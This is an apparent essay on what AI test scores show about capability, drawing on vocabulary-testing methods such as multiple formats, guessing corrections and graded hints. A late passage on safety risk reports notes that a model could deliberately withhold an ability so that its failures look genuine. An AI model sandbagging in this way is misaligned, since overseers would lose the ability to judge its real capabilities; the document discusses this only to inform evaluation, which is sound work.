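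Webb's students were learning the words from scratch, so the experiments don't show how much practice a learner needs before she can produce a word she already understands. A researcher could find out by having learners practise producing some words they already understand and some that are new to them. If the familiar words took far less practice, that would resemble the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one.

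How much a learner has left to learn probably depends on what they don't yet know about the word. Someone who writes "fragrent" only has to correct one letter, while someone who recognises "fragrant" only as a word to do with flowers still has to learn most of its meaning.

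## What a test score supports about a model's capability

Evaluators rarely know how much a model still has to learn before it can do a task. They have a test score and must decide what follows from it. Three conclusions are tempting:

- The model failed the test, so it cannot do the task.
- The model cannot recognise correct work, so it cannot produce it.
- The model recognises correct work, so it is close to producing it, just as a child who understands a word will probably say it soon.

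### From failing a test to lacking the ability

This argument needs two premises:

1. The model failed at the task itself.
2. A model able to do the task would have passed.

The first premise can be false even when the score is zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can tell that another person is mistaken. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

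An evaluator can check for such problems, and sometimes they matter little. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave elementary questions to 18 models. About 5% of the 5,823 failed attempts contained no wrong answer, usually because the provider had blocked the response or the model had run out of space. Counting those attempts as correct would have changed the ranking only by swapping three pairs of neighbouring models.

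The second premise is harder to defend. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three things that can make a capable model fail. One is task demands. Language models did well at puzzles about how one string of letters relates to another, but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

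Too little computation can also make a model fail at a task it is capable of. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps it preferred "jars", and after more steps it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. Finally, a model can fail because two processes in the same network interfere with each other. One small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new problems until further training removed the memorised answers.

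If evaluators could blame every failure on task demands, no failure would count against a model. Hu and Frank distinguish these demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes its task demands. A model that fails only with larger numbers has a real limit in arithmetic. The shuffled alphabet is a less clear case, because keeping track of an unfamiliar order is arguably part of reasoning about it. Either way, the failure is a problem for a company that wants to use the model for such work.

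How much a failure should count depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, and that a model which can't will certainly fail. If a capable model would fail 40% of the time, one failure lowers the chance that this model is capable to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%.

If a capable model would fail the test only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is capable to about 5%. Testing again under different conditions is more informative than repeating the same test, since whatever hid the ability the first time will probably hide it again under the same conditions.

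### Comparing people and machines fairly

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to vary conditions in this way. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface, so they probably expect things to fall. They drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

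Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be what prevents them, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language than their failure to speak.

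Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: giving the machine people's limits, giving people the machine's limits, and adapting the task to each. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where such a change reversed a result. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

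A test can also be unfair to a model by judging it against an inflated idea of what humans can do, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this could happen in grammar tests if researchers dismiss people's mistakes as slips but count a model's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't know the rule.

Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model's success shouldn't be dismissed just because its method differs from people's. A model that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, while one that looks up memorised sums is not, because it can't handle new ones. This seems right, although a test score alone can't distinguish the two models unless the questions are new to them.

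Fairness matters most to someone who wants to know whether people and models have the same underlying ability. An employer deciding whether a model can do a job should test it under the conditions of that job, even if those conditions put the model at a disadvantage.

### From poor judgement to poor production

The second argument also has two premises:

1. The model cannot recognise correct work.
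2. Producing correct work requires recognising it.

A model may fail a recognition test only because the wrong answers were very misleading. Hu and Frank note that researchers looking for weaknesses choose harder wrong answers than researchers who want to discover what a model can do. This objection is much weaker if the wrong answers are mistakes the model itself tends to make, because a model that can't tell those mistakes from correct work will have trouble correcting its own work.

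The second premise is false as a general rule, since the Turkish children used verb endings they couldn't interpret. The model also doesn't have to do the recognising itself. Anyone with a good set of automatic tests can pick out its working programs, even if the model can't identify them. For a laboratory protocol, the outside check might be a slow and expensive experiment, so the model's poor judgement would hold the user back more.

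A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A model that can't recognise mistakes can't reliably correct them unless something outside the model checks its work. There is some evidence that models are weak at both judging and producing work that can't be checked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But these were different tasks, so the results don't show that poor judgement caused the poor designs. The models may have lacked good ideas.

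### From recognition to production, as in children

The third argument has one more premise than the others:

1. The model recognises correct work.
2. Children who understand a word usually go on to say it.
3. Models resemble children in whatever makes production follow understanding.

A multiple-choice score is weak support for the first premise when the options reveal the answer. The second premise is true of toddlers and single words, but not of much else. Some people understand their grandmother's language all their lives without speaking it, and most people who can recognize a good novel will never write one.

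The third premise has at least two testable implications. One is that the gap should close as models develop. The gap closes in several of the experiments described earlier, though not on the trick question about the chair and the coat.

The other prediction is that the particular items a model recognises should be the ones it can produce, or nearly produce. The evidence for this prediction is worse. Chandak and colleagues tested a small model on hard mathematics problems and found almost no relation between the items it recognised and the ones it could produce.

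Children also keep learning, whereas a released model usually doesn't change. A toddler who understands "shoe" will hear the word again, try to say it, and get a response from her parents. A model's recognition of something is therefore reasonable evidence about what the developer's next model might do. It is also a reason to try harder to get the current model to produce what it recognizes, but poor evidence of whether that will succeed.

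### Facts and long tasks

A toddler who can't yet say "shoe" is missing one word, whereas many of the tasks that worry evaluators, such as breaking into a computer network, take many steps. A model can know every relevant fact and still fail at them. If a task has 20 steps and the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing the whole task. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

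A multiple-choice test of the facts behind each step would not measure how errors accumulate over a task. A model that scores 95% on the test and is equally accurate at each step would complete 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent.

The arithmetic no longer holds if the model can correct its errors. Let *p* be the chance of getting a step right and *d* the chance of noticing a mistake. If the model retries once whenever it notices one, and never rejects a correct step, its success rate per step becomes

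*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*.

The table shows the effect when *p* is 0.95:

| Error correction | Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Notices 80% of mistakes, retries once | 98.8% | 79% |
| Notices every mistake, retries once | 99.75% | 95% |
| Notices every mistake and retries without limit, but can never fix half of them | 97.5% | 60% |

Correction helps a lot if the model notices its mistakes, can undo them, and has a real chance of doing better next time. It can undo a faulty line of code, for example, but not a sent email. Noticing a mistake is a kind of recognition, so a recognition test can be relevant to long tasks, even though recognising a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have written it.

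Steps may also depend on each other. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time could complete the whole task in 95% of attempts, if it always gets either every step right or every step wrong. It could also never complete the task, if each attempt goes wrong at exactly one step. A score of 95% on separate steps is therefore consistent with any success rate on the whole task from 0% to 95%.

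Testing whole tasks avoids the problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete tasks of about four hours 90% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks of under half an hour. Real failures probably don't come at a constant rate, so these are rough illustrations.

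### Best, typical and reliable performance

"The model can do this" may mean that it sometimes succeeds (best performance), usually succeeds (typical performance) or succeeds every time (reliability). Kelly and colleagues measured all three.

Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which differ in details such as names or layout but require the same reasoning. Each model tried every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how it would do in four tries. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

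| Model | Right at least once in four tries | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.4% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Small differences between models on single tries became large when all 16 had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on all 16.

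An unreliable model may fail a question on some tries or on almost every try. GPT-6 Luna often got the same question right on one try and wrong on another. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did, but it almost always got a few questions wrong. If its failures had been random, its 97.8% pass rate per try would have let it pass all 16 tries only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. The last row of the earlier table, which assumes that half of the mistakes can't be fixed, may therefore be fairly realistic, at least for questions like these.

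Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures, since the models got at least one of 16 tries right in nearly every family of questions. This standard is generous, because a model that always fails one of a family's four questions still gets credit if it can answer another. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial question. That version accounted for 78 failed attempts out of 108, and the other three together produced 11. Reviewers had found that all four versions required the same reasoning, but the hard one probably required something extra.

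The benchmark also doesn't show how reliable models are on everyday questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so everyday questions are probably easier.

The drop from 97% to 86% also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people answered one question from each family, with pen and paper but no calculator or internet, and got 90.8% right. Someone with that accuracy on four separate questions would get all four right about 68% of the time, which is lower than the best models' 86%. Even this overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had removed every question that more than one of the four got wrong. On the other hand, the participants may have been careless because the questions were dull. Nobody measured how consistent one person is over repeated tries, so the drop is evidence about the models but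 not about how they compare with people.

The three kinds of claim need different tests:

| Test | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, one try | Typical performance at choosing among those options | Whether the model could write the answer |
| Written answer, one try | Typical performance at producing short answers | Rare successes and rare failures |
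| Written answer, many tries, credit for any success | Best performance | Whether the user could find the right answer among the wrong ones |
| Many tries and several versions, credit only if all are right | Reliability on that kind of question | Performance on longer work |
| Whole tasks, graded at the end | Typical performance on tasks of that length | Best performance and reliability, unless the model repeats each task |
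| Probes and token probabilities | That the model contains information about the answer | All three kinds of performance at producing it |

The usual single-try score doesn't measure a model's best performance or its reliability well. Somebody worried about misuse needs to know the best performance, because an attacker can try again and keep the one attempt that works. A hospital that wants a model to read prescriptions needs to know how reliably the model reads them.

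### How much researchers disclose

Readers need to know how researchers tested a model to judge what a failure means, but they often can't find out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test.

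A model's score can depend heavily on its reasoning setting. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 16 tries in 67.6% of families at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. A paper that reported either number without the setting would mislead readers, even though the number was accurate.

About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole rather than about the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a made-up but typical case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, then write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract might reasonably conclude that better models fail too.

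The auditors also estimated how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. The median gap was about 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or around 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate is less certain than the figures on disclosure, because most papers didn't give a test date and the auditors had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points. The audit doesn't show that any paper's conclusion would change with a newer model or better prompts.

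Organisations that specialise in evaluations are more aware of the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR on tasks where a model uses tools over many steps, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute treats a benchmark result as a snapshot that makes sense only as part of a trend. But evaluators can still be short of time. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mostly on information from the developer, Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

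### Relying on what a model cannot do

Judgements about safety now rely heavily on the inference that a model that fails a task is unable to do it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

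Tests alone may not be able to support the premise that a capable model would have passed them. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 as a quick way to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but to reach that judgment it had to rely partly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic.

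The limit may also be getting closer. In November, METR published a second review of the same Anthropic report, this time on the automation of AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some of the evidence for limited capabilities comes from outside the laboratory. In its March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. In its May review on automated research, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of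 later evidence that the model couldn't automate research in key areas. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that anyone had automated such an area.

Public use provides useful evidence about a model's abilities because users try far more prompts than any evaluator could, and many of them want to automate their own jobs. It is weaker evidence about abilities that few people look for, or that people would keep secret if they found them. It provides no evidence about a model that only the developer's staff have used. If a model deliberately withheld an ability, its failures in public use would look the same as its failures in a test.

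## What evaluators could borrow from language testing

A test score on its own doesn't show why a model failed. Language testers have the same problem with learners, and they usually deal with it by combining several imperfect tests of the same words. Six of their practices could help evaluators:

| Practice | Purpose | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several versions of each question | Separates failing to recognise an answer from failing to produce it | Two to four times as many questions | Options can reveal the answer |
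| Strict and lenient scores | Separates near misses from complete failures | Very little | Somebody has to decide what is partly right |
| Invented items | Exposes false claims of knowledge | Cheap to write, harder to write well | The model may spot them |
| Correction for guessing | Removes the expected number of lucky guesses | Nothing | Not all guesses are blind |
| Graded hints | Shows how much help the model needs | Several hints per question and many extra runs | Hints can reveal the answer |
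| Checking formats against real work | Shows which score to rely on | High, because somebody has to grade real work | The result may not hold for the next model |

AI researchers already use some of these, though mostly one at a time.

### Several versions of each question

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model's knowledge of programming faults, such as a race condition, in which two parts of a program interfere because of their timing. She can describe the fault and ask for its name, or give the name and ask for a description, and she can do either with or without multiple-choice options. These four combinations are Laufer and Goldstein's four modes, and Calderon and colleagues already do something similar with facts from Wikipedia.

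Models are easier to test in this way than people. If evaluators ask each question in a new conversation, the model normally carries nothing over from one version to the next, so the order of the tests doesn't matter.

A model may have seen published questions in training. If the options were included, it may remember the right one without being able to answer the same question in other words. The gap between its receptive and productive scores would then partly measure its exposure to the test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing every version themselves and keeping them private, but that costs more, and outsiders can't check the questions.

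Options can also give the answer away, so before relying on a test, it is worth training a small model on the options alone, as Chandak and colleagues did. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images with ten options each, their model got 51% right without seeing the questions or the images.

### Free answers with two scores

Removing the options solves this problem, but then somebody has to grade the answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching. The model answers without options, and a second model compares its answer with a reference answer and decides whether they mean the same thing. On hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers by fixed rules, they measured how well several methods agreed with the correct grades:

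| Method | Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
| --- | --- |
| Matching to a reference answer, by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Matching to a reference answer, by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Grading without a reference answer, by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A small model with the reference answer graded better than a very large model without it. Judging the options separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model could answer, and the averages alone would not reveal this.

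Recent models judged whether a response matched the reference answer about as reliably as human graders on questions with answers in ordinary language. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given answer options. They often solved the problem first, failed to find their answer in the list, and started again. Some well-known benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, already use this kind of grading.

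Answer matching works best when a question has one right answer. For a computer program, it makes more sense to run the code. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, because a model that does well only with the matcher may be fooling it.

Evaluators could make a small addition by scoring answers both strictly and leniently. For the question about where Oasis first played, "the Boardwalk" is fully correct and "a club in Manchester" is partly correct. Calderon and colleagues' grader already labels answers that are right at a different level of detail, but their score excludes these answers. Excluding them made little difference because they were rare, but they are probably more common when questions need longer answers.

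Grading the same answers twice takes little extra work. Evaluators should decide what counts as partly right before seeing any results, because they may be tempted to grade generously when they expect a model to do well and harshly when they don't.

### Invented items and lucky guesses

The easiest way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask it, but the model might answer yes every time. Suppose an evaluator asks whether it knows each of 100 real programming functions and 100 invented ones, and it answers yes for 90 of the real ones and 30 of the invented ones. The correction used in yes/no vocabulary tests puts the share of real functions it knows at (0.90 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 86%.

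The correction works only if the invented names are convincing. A model that can recognize made-up names will reject them but may still falsely claim to know real functions. If it claimed to know only two of the invented functions, its corrected score would be almost 90%, even if 20 of its 90 claims to know real functions were false.

The evaluator could check whether the invented names resemble real ones by training a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does well on names left out of its training data, the invented names are too easy to spot. She could also ask the model to explain a random sample of the functions it marked as known, which detects false answers directly but takes longer to grade.

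Questions with false assumptions, such as one about the present king of France, already test whether models accept that something exists when it doesn't. Using invented items to correct a score for bluffing appears to be less common.

In multiple-choice tests, the correction for guessing removes too little from the score when a model makes informed guesses, as it does when learners make them. If the model declined to answer some questions, the correction removes too much, because it subtracts for guesses the model never made. Evaluators should therefore report the raw score and the number of unanswered questions next to the corrected score.

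### Graded hints

In dynamic assessment, the tester deliberately helps the learner and records how much help the learner needs, whereas helping would spoil the result of an ordinary test. The approach comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. *Dynamic assessment of L2 development* (Lantolf and Poehner, 2004) explains how to use the approach for second languages.

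The tester can give this help in an open conversation or from a script. *Computerized dynamic assessment of implicature comprehension in L2 Chinese* (Qin and van Compernolle, 2021) used a script to test 67 American university students on 24 questions about indirect meaning. In one, Lucy tells Mike, who needs somewhere to stay, that her dorm is full, and the student picks one of five interpretations. After one wrong answer, the student heard the recording again. After two, the student got a hint in the form of a question about why Lucy was talking about her dorm, and after three, a question about whether she was going to let Mike stay. A right answer earned four points on the first attempt and one point less on each later attempt.

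The students averaged 72.8 points out of 96 without help and 85.5 with it. An elementary student and an advanced student both scored 44 without help, but with hints the elementary student reached 77 and the advanced one only 66. Qin and van Compernolle argue that results with help are more informative about learners than unaided results alone.

Guessing makes this less certain. A student with 44 points had missed 13 questions. If she had ignored the hints and picked at random from the options she hadn't tried, she would have gained 1.5 points per question on average and finished with about 63.5, only slightly below the advanced student's 66. Qin and van Compernolle reply that the students needed fewer attempts as the test went on, which suggests that they were learning from it, although the later questions may have been easier. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by giving hints on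 free-answer questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

AI researchers have already used hints to forecast model performance. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution to each problem, with the final answer removed. Accuracy rose smoothly as models received more of the solution, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. The researchers then used small models' scores with hints to forecast larger models' scores without hints. Across several families of models, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

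This supports the idea behind dynamic assessment, that performance with help predicts later performance without it. But the later performance is that of a larger model, so it doesn't show that the small model was about to solve the problems alone.

A hint can give away most of a solution without stating the answer. For example, a model that sees all but the last line of a solution may only have to add two numbers. *HintEval* (2025), a software toolkit, can rate how far a hint narrows the possible answers and how much of the answer it reveals. An evaluator could also give the hints to another model without the question. If that model can name the answer, the hints reveal too much.

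Some help works without revealing the answer, though. *The effect of test format on productive recall of derivatives* found that putting words in context helped 107 learners of English produce derived forms, and helped those with larger vocabularies more. If the context had given the answers away, we would expect learners with smaller vocabularies to have gained at least as much.

Models also get some questions right on a second attempt without any hint. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested two models on 255 puzzles, 40 of which came with hints from the people who had posted them. Removing the hints lowered the scores on those 40 puzzles by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The other 215 puzzles were identical in both runs. The models' average scores on them hardly changed, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right.

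An evaluator who gives hints only after failures would credit the hints with every puzzle the model then solves, including any it would have solved just by trying again. To estimate how many it would have solved without hints, she should also give the model the same number of extra tries while telling it only that its last answer was wrong.

More help doesn't always improve a model's performance. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models increasing amounts of a chain of reasoning and found that, on 68% to 75% of problems, a model could succeed with one amount and fail with a larger one. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, so it is safer to test each level of help several times.

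### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. An evaluator gives a model 100 questions in each format. When the model fails a free-answer question, it gets up to three hints, and only a fully correct answer counts.

| Format | Correct out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Four options | 82 |
| Four options, corrected for blind guessing | 76 |
| Free answer, strict scoring | 41 |
| Free answer, lenient scoring | 58 |
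| Free answer, strict scoring, with graded hints | 70 |

The correction from 82 to 76 is right if the model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer. If it could always rule out two wrong options, it knew only 64 of the answers. The true figure could be lower still if the model could infer some answers from the wording of the options.

The corrected multiple-choice score is 35 points higher than the strict free-answer score, but this gap may not all be hidden knowledge. Seventeen of the free answers were partly right, so about half of the gap could come from imprecise answers. The evaluator should read those 17 answers, because a misspelt name is usually harmless but a dose in the wrong unit is not. The other 18 points may come from answers that the model can recognise but not recall, or from options that make the right answer stand out, and the evaluator can't separate the two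 using these scores.

The totals also don't show how many questions the model got right both by choosing the answer and by writing it. The number could be anywhere from 23 to 41, and we would expect about 34 (82% of 41) if the two abilities were unrelated. An overlap near 41 would suggest that the model recognises almost everything it can produce. If the overlap were near 34, the multiple-choice results wouldn't help predict which answers the model can write.

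Hints raised the strict score from 41 to 70, so they seem to have fixed 29 of the 59 failures. Suppose the model would have got 11 of those 29 right with three more tries and no hints. Then only about 18 needed the hints. Even for those, the evaluator can't tell whether the model retrieved an answer it already had or worked it out from the hint. The 30 questions it never got right may be beyond it, or may need a different kind of help.

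Who could give the hints also matters. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, showed models worked examples, choosing those that most raised the probability of the right answer. A user who doesn't know the answer can't choose examples this way. Choosing them for their similarity to the question, which a user could do, gave results around 20% lower. The person who wrote the hints in the invented test also knew the answers, so 70 probably overstates what someone without that knowledge could get from the model.

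The six-point difference between 76 and 70 means very little. The two scores measure different things, and each is based on 100 questions, which gives it a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points.

If the model both chose and wrote the right answer to 38 questions, the evaluator's report could read like this:

> Without help, the model answered 41 of 100 questions fully correctly and another 17 partly correctly. With up to three hints, it answered 70 fully correctly, but about 11 of the additional 29 would probably have come from extra tries alone. When given four options, it chose correctly on 82 questions, or 76 after correction for blind guessing. It both chose and wrote the right answer to 38. These results do not set an upper limit on its knowledge, because the evaluators did not try tools, further training or other hints.

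### Choosing the format that predicts real use

Evaluators deciding which score to rely on could do as vocabulary researchers do and check which test best predicts what people can do outside it. In McLean and colleagues' study, a five-minute test in which students translated about 50 English words into Japanese had a correlation of .76 with their reading scores. An hour of multiple choice, enough for about 770 words, reached only .72, so the extra questions didn't make up for the worse format.

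Choosing a test by its label is also unsafe. Fitzpatrick and Clenton (2017), in *Making sense of learner performance on tests of productive vocabulary knowledge*, gave 80 Japanese students two well-known tests of productive vocabulary. In one, students wrote down the first four words that came to mind for each of 30 prompt words. In the other, they wrote essays. Both tests are scored by the share of uncommon words, but the scores had a correlation of only .19, which was not statistically significant.

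An evaluator could do a similar check with real work. For example, a company that wants a model to answer customers could grade the model's answers to a few hundred real questions, then see which of the cheaper test formats best predicts those grades.

Comparing many models this way can be misleading. Newer models tend to do better at everything, so almost any two tests will rank them similarly. A more demanding check is whether a single model's test scores on different topics predict which topics it handles well in practice. This check takes a lot of grading, and the company may have to repeat it for the next model.

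### Long practical tasks

Long practical tasks have no obvious multiple-choice equivalent, since a week of programming can't be presented as a list of options. But an evaluator can use multiple-choice questions to test some of the judgements the work requires, such as which plan is better or where a mistake is.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human researchers was 77%. With so few pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may have been little better than guessing. The test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and those preferences may not reliably predict which proposals would succeed.

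Finding errors in other people's work has a clearer right answer. The evaluator could give the model some laboratory protocols with known errors and some without any. The sound protocols would serve the same purpose as invented words in a vocabulary test. If the model flags 80% of the flawed protocols and 50% of the sound ones, the same correction as before gives an estimate that it really notices errors in about 60% of the flawed ones.

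This would help fill in the earlier calculation about long tasks, where success depended heavily on how often a model detected its own mistakes. Mistakes from the model's own earlier attempts would be better than ones an evaluator plants, which may be easier to find.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) divides real research work into parts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, each with 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked with the same coding model and computing budget. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

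TasteVal isn't a receptive test, because the model has to come up with the experiments. It only removes the need to write the code, much as letting a toddler point removes the need to pronounce a word. To find out whether dividing the work this way changed the results, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its efficiency compared with the experts was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the work divided. Having to write the code apparently didn't hold this model back, although the results were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

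Another of their experiments comes closer to testing understanding. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and predicted the score each one produced. By one measure, models have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation would allow. Once somebody has run the experiments, this kind of test takes fairly few resources, and the answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. But a model that predicts an experiment's result might never have thought of the experiment on its own.

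In the transcripts, the strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

TasteVal's tasks come with a quick and reliable way to score progress, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, the model's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores available. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.
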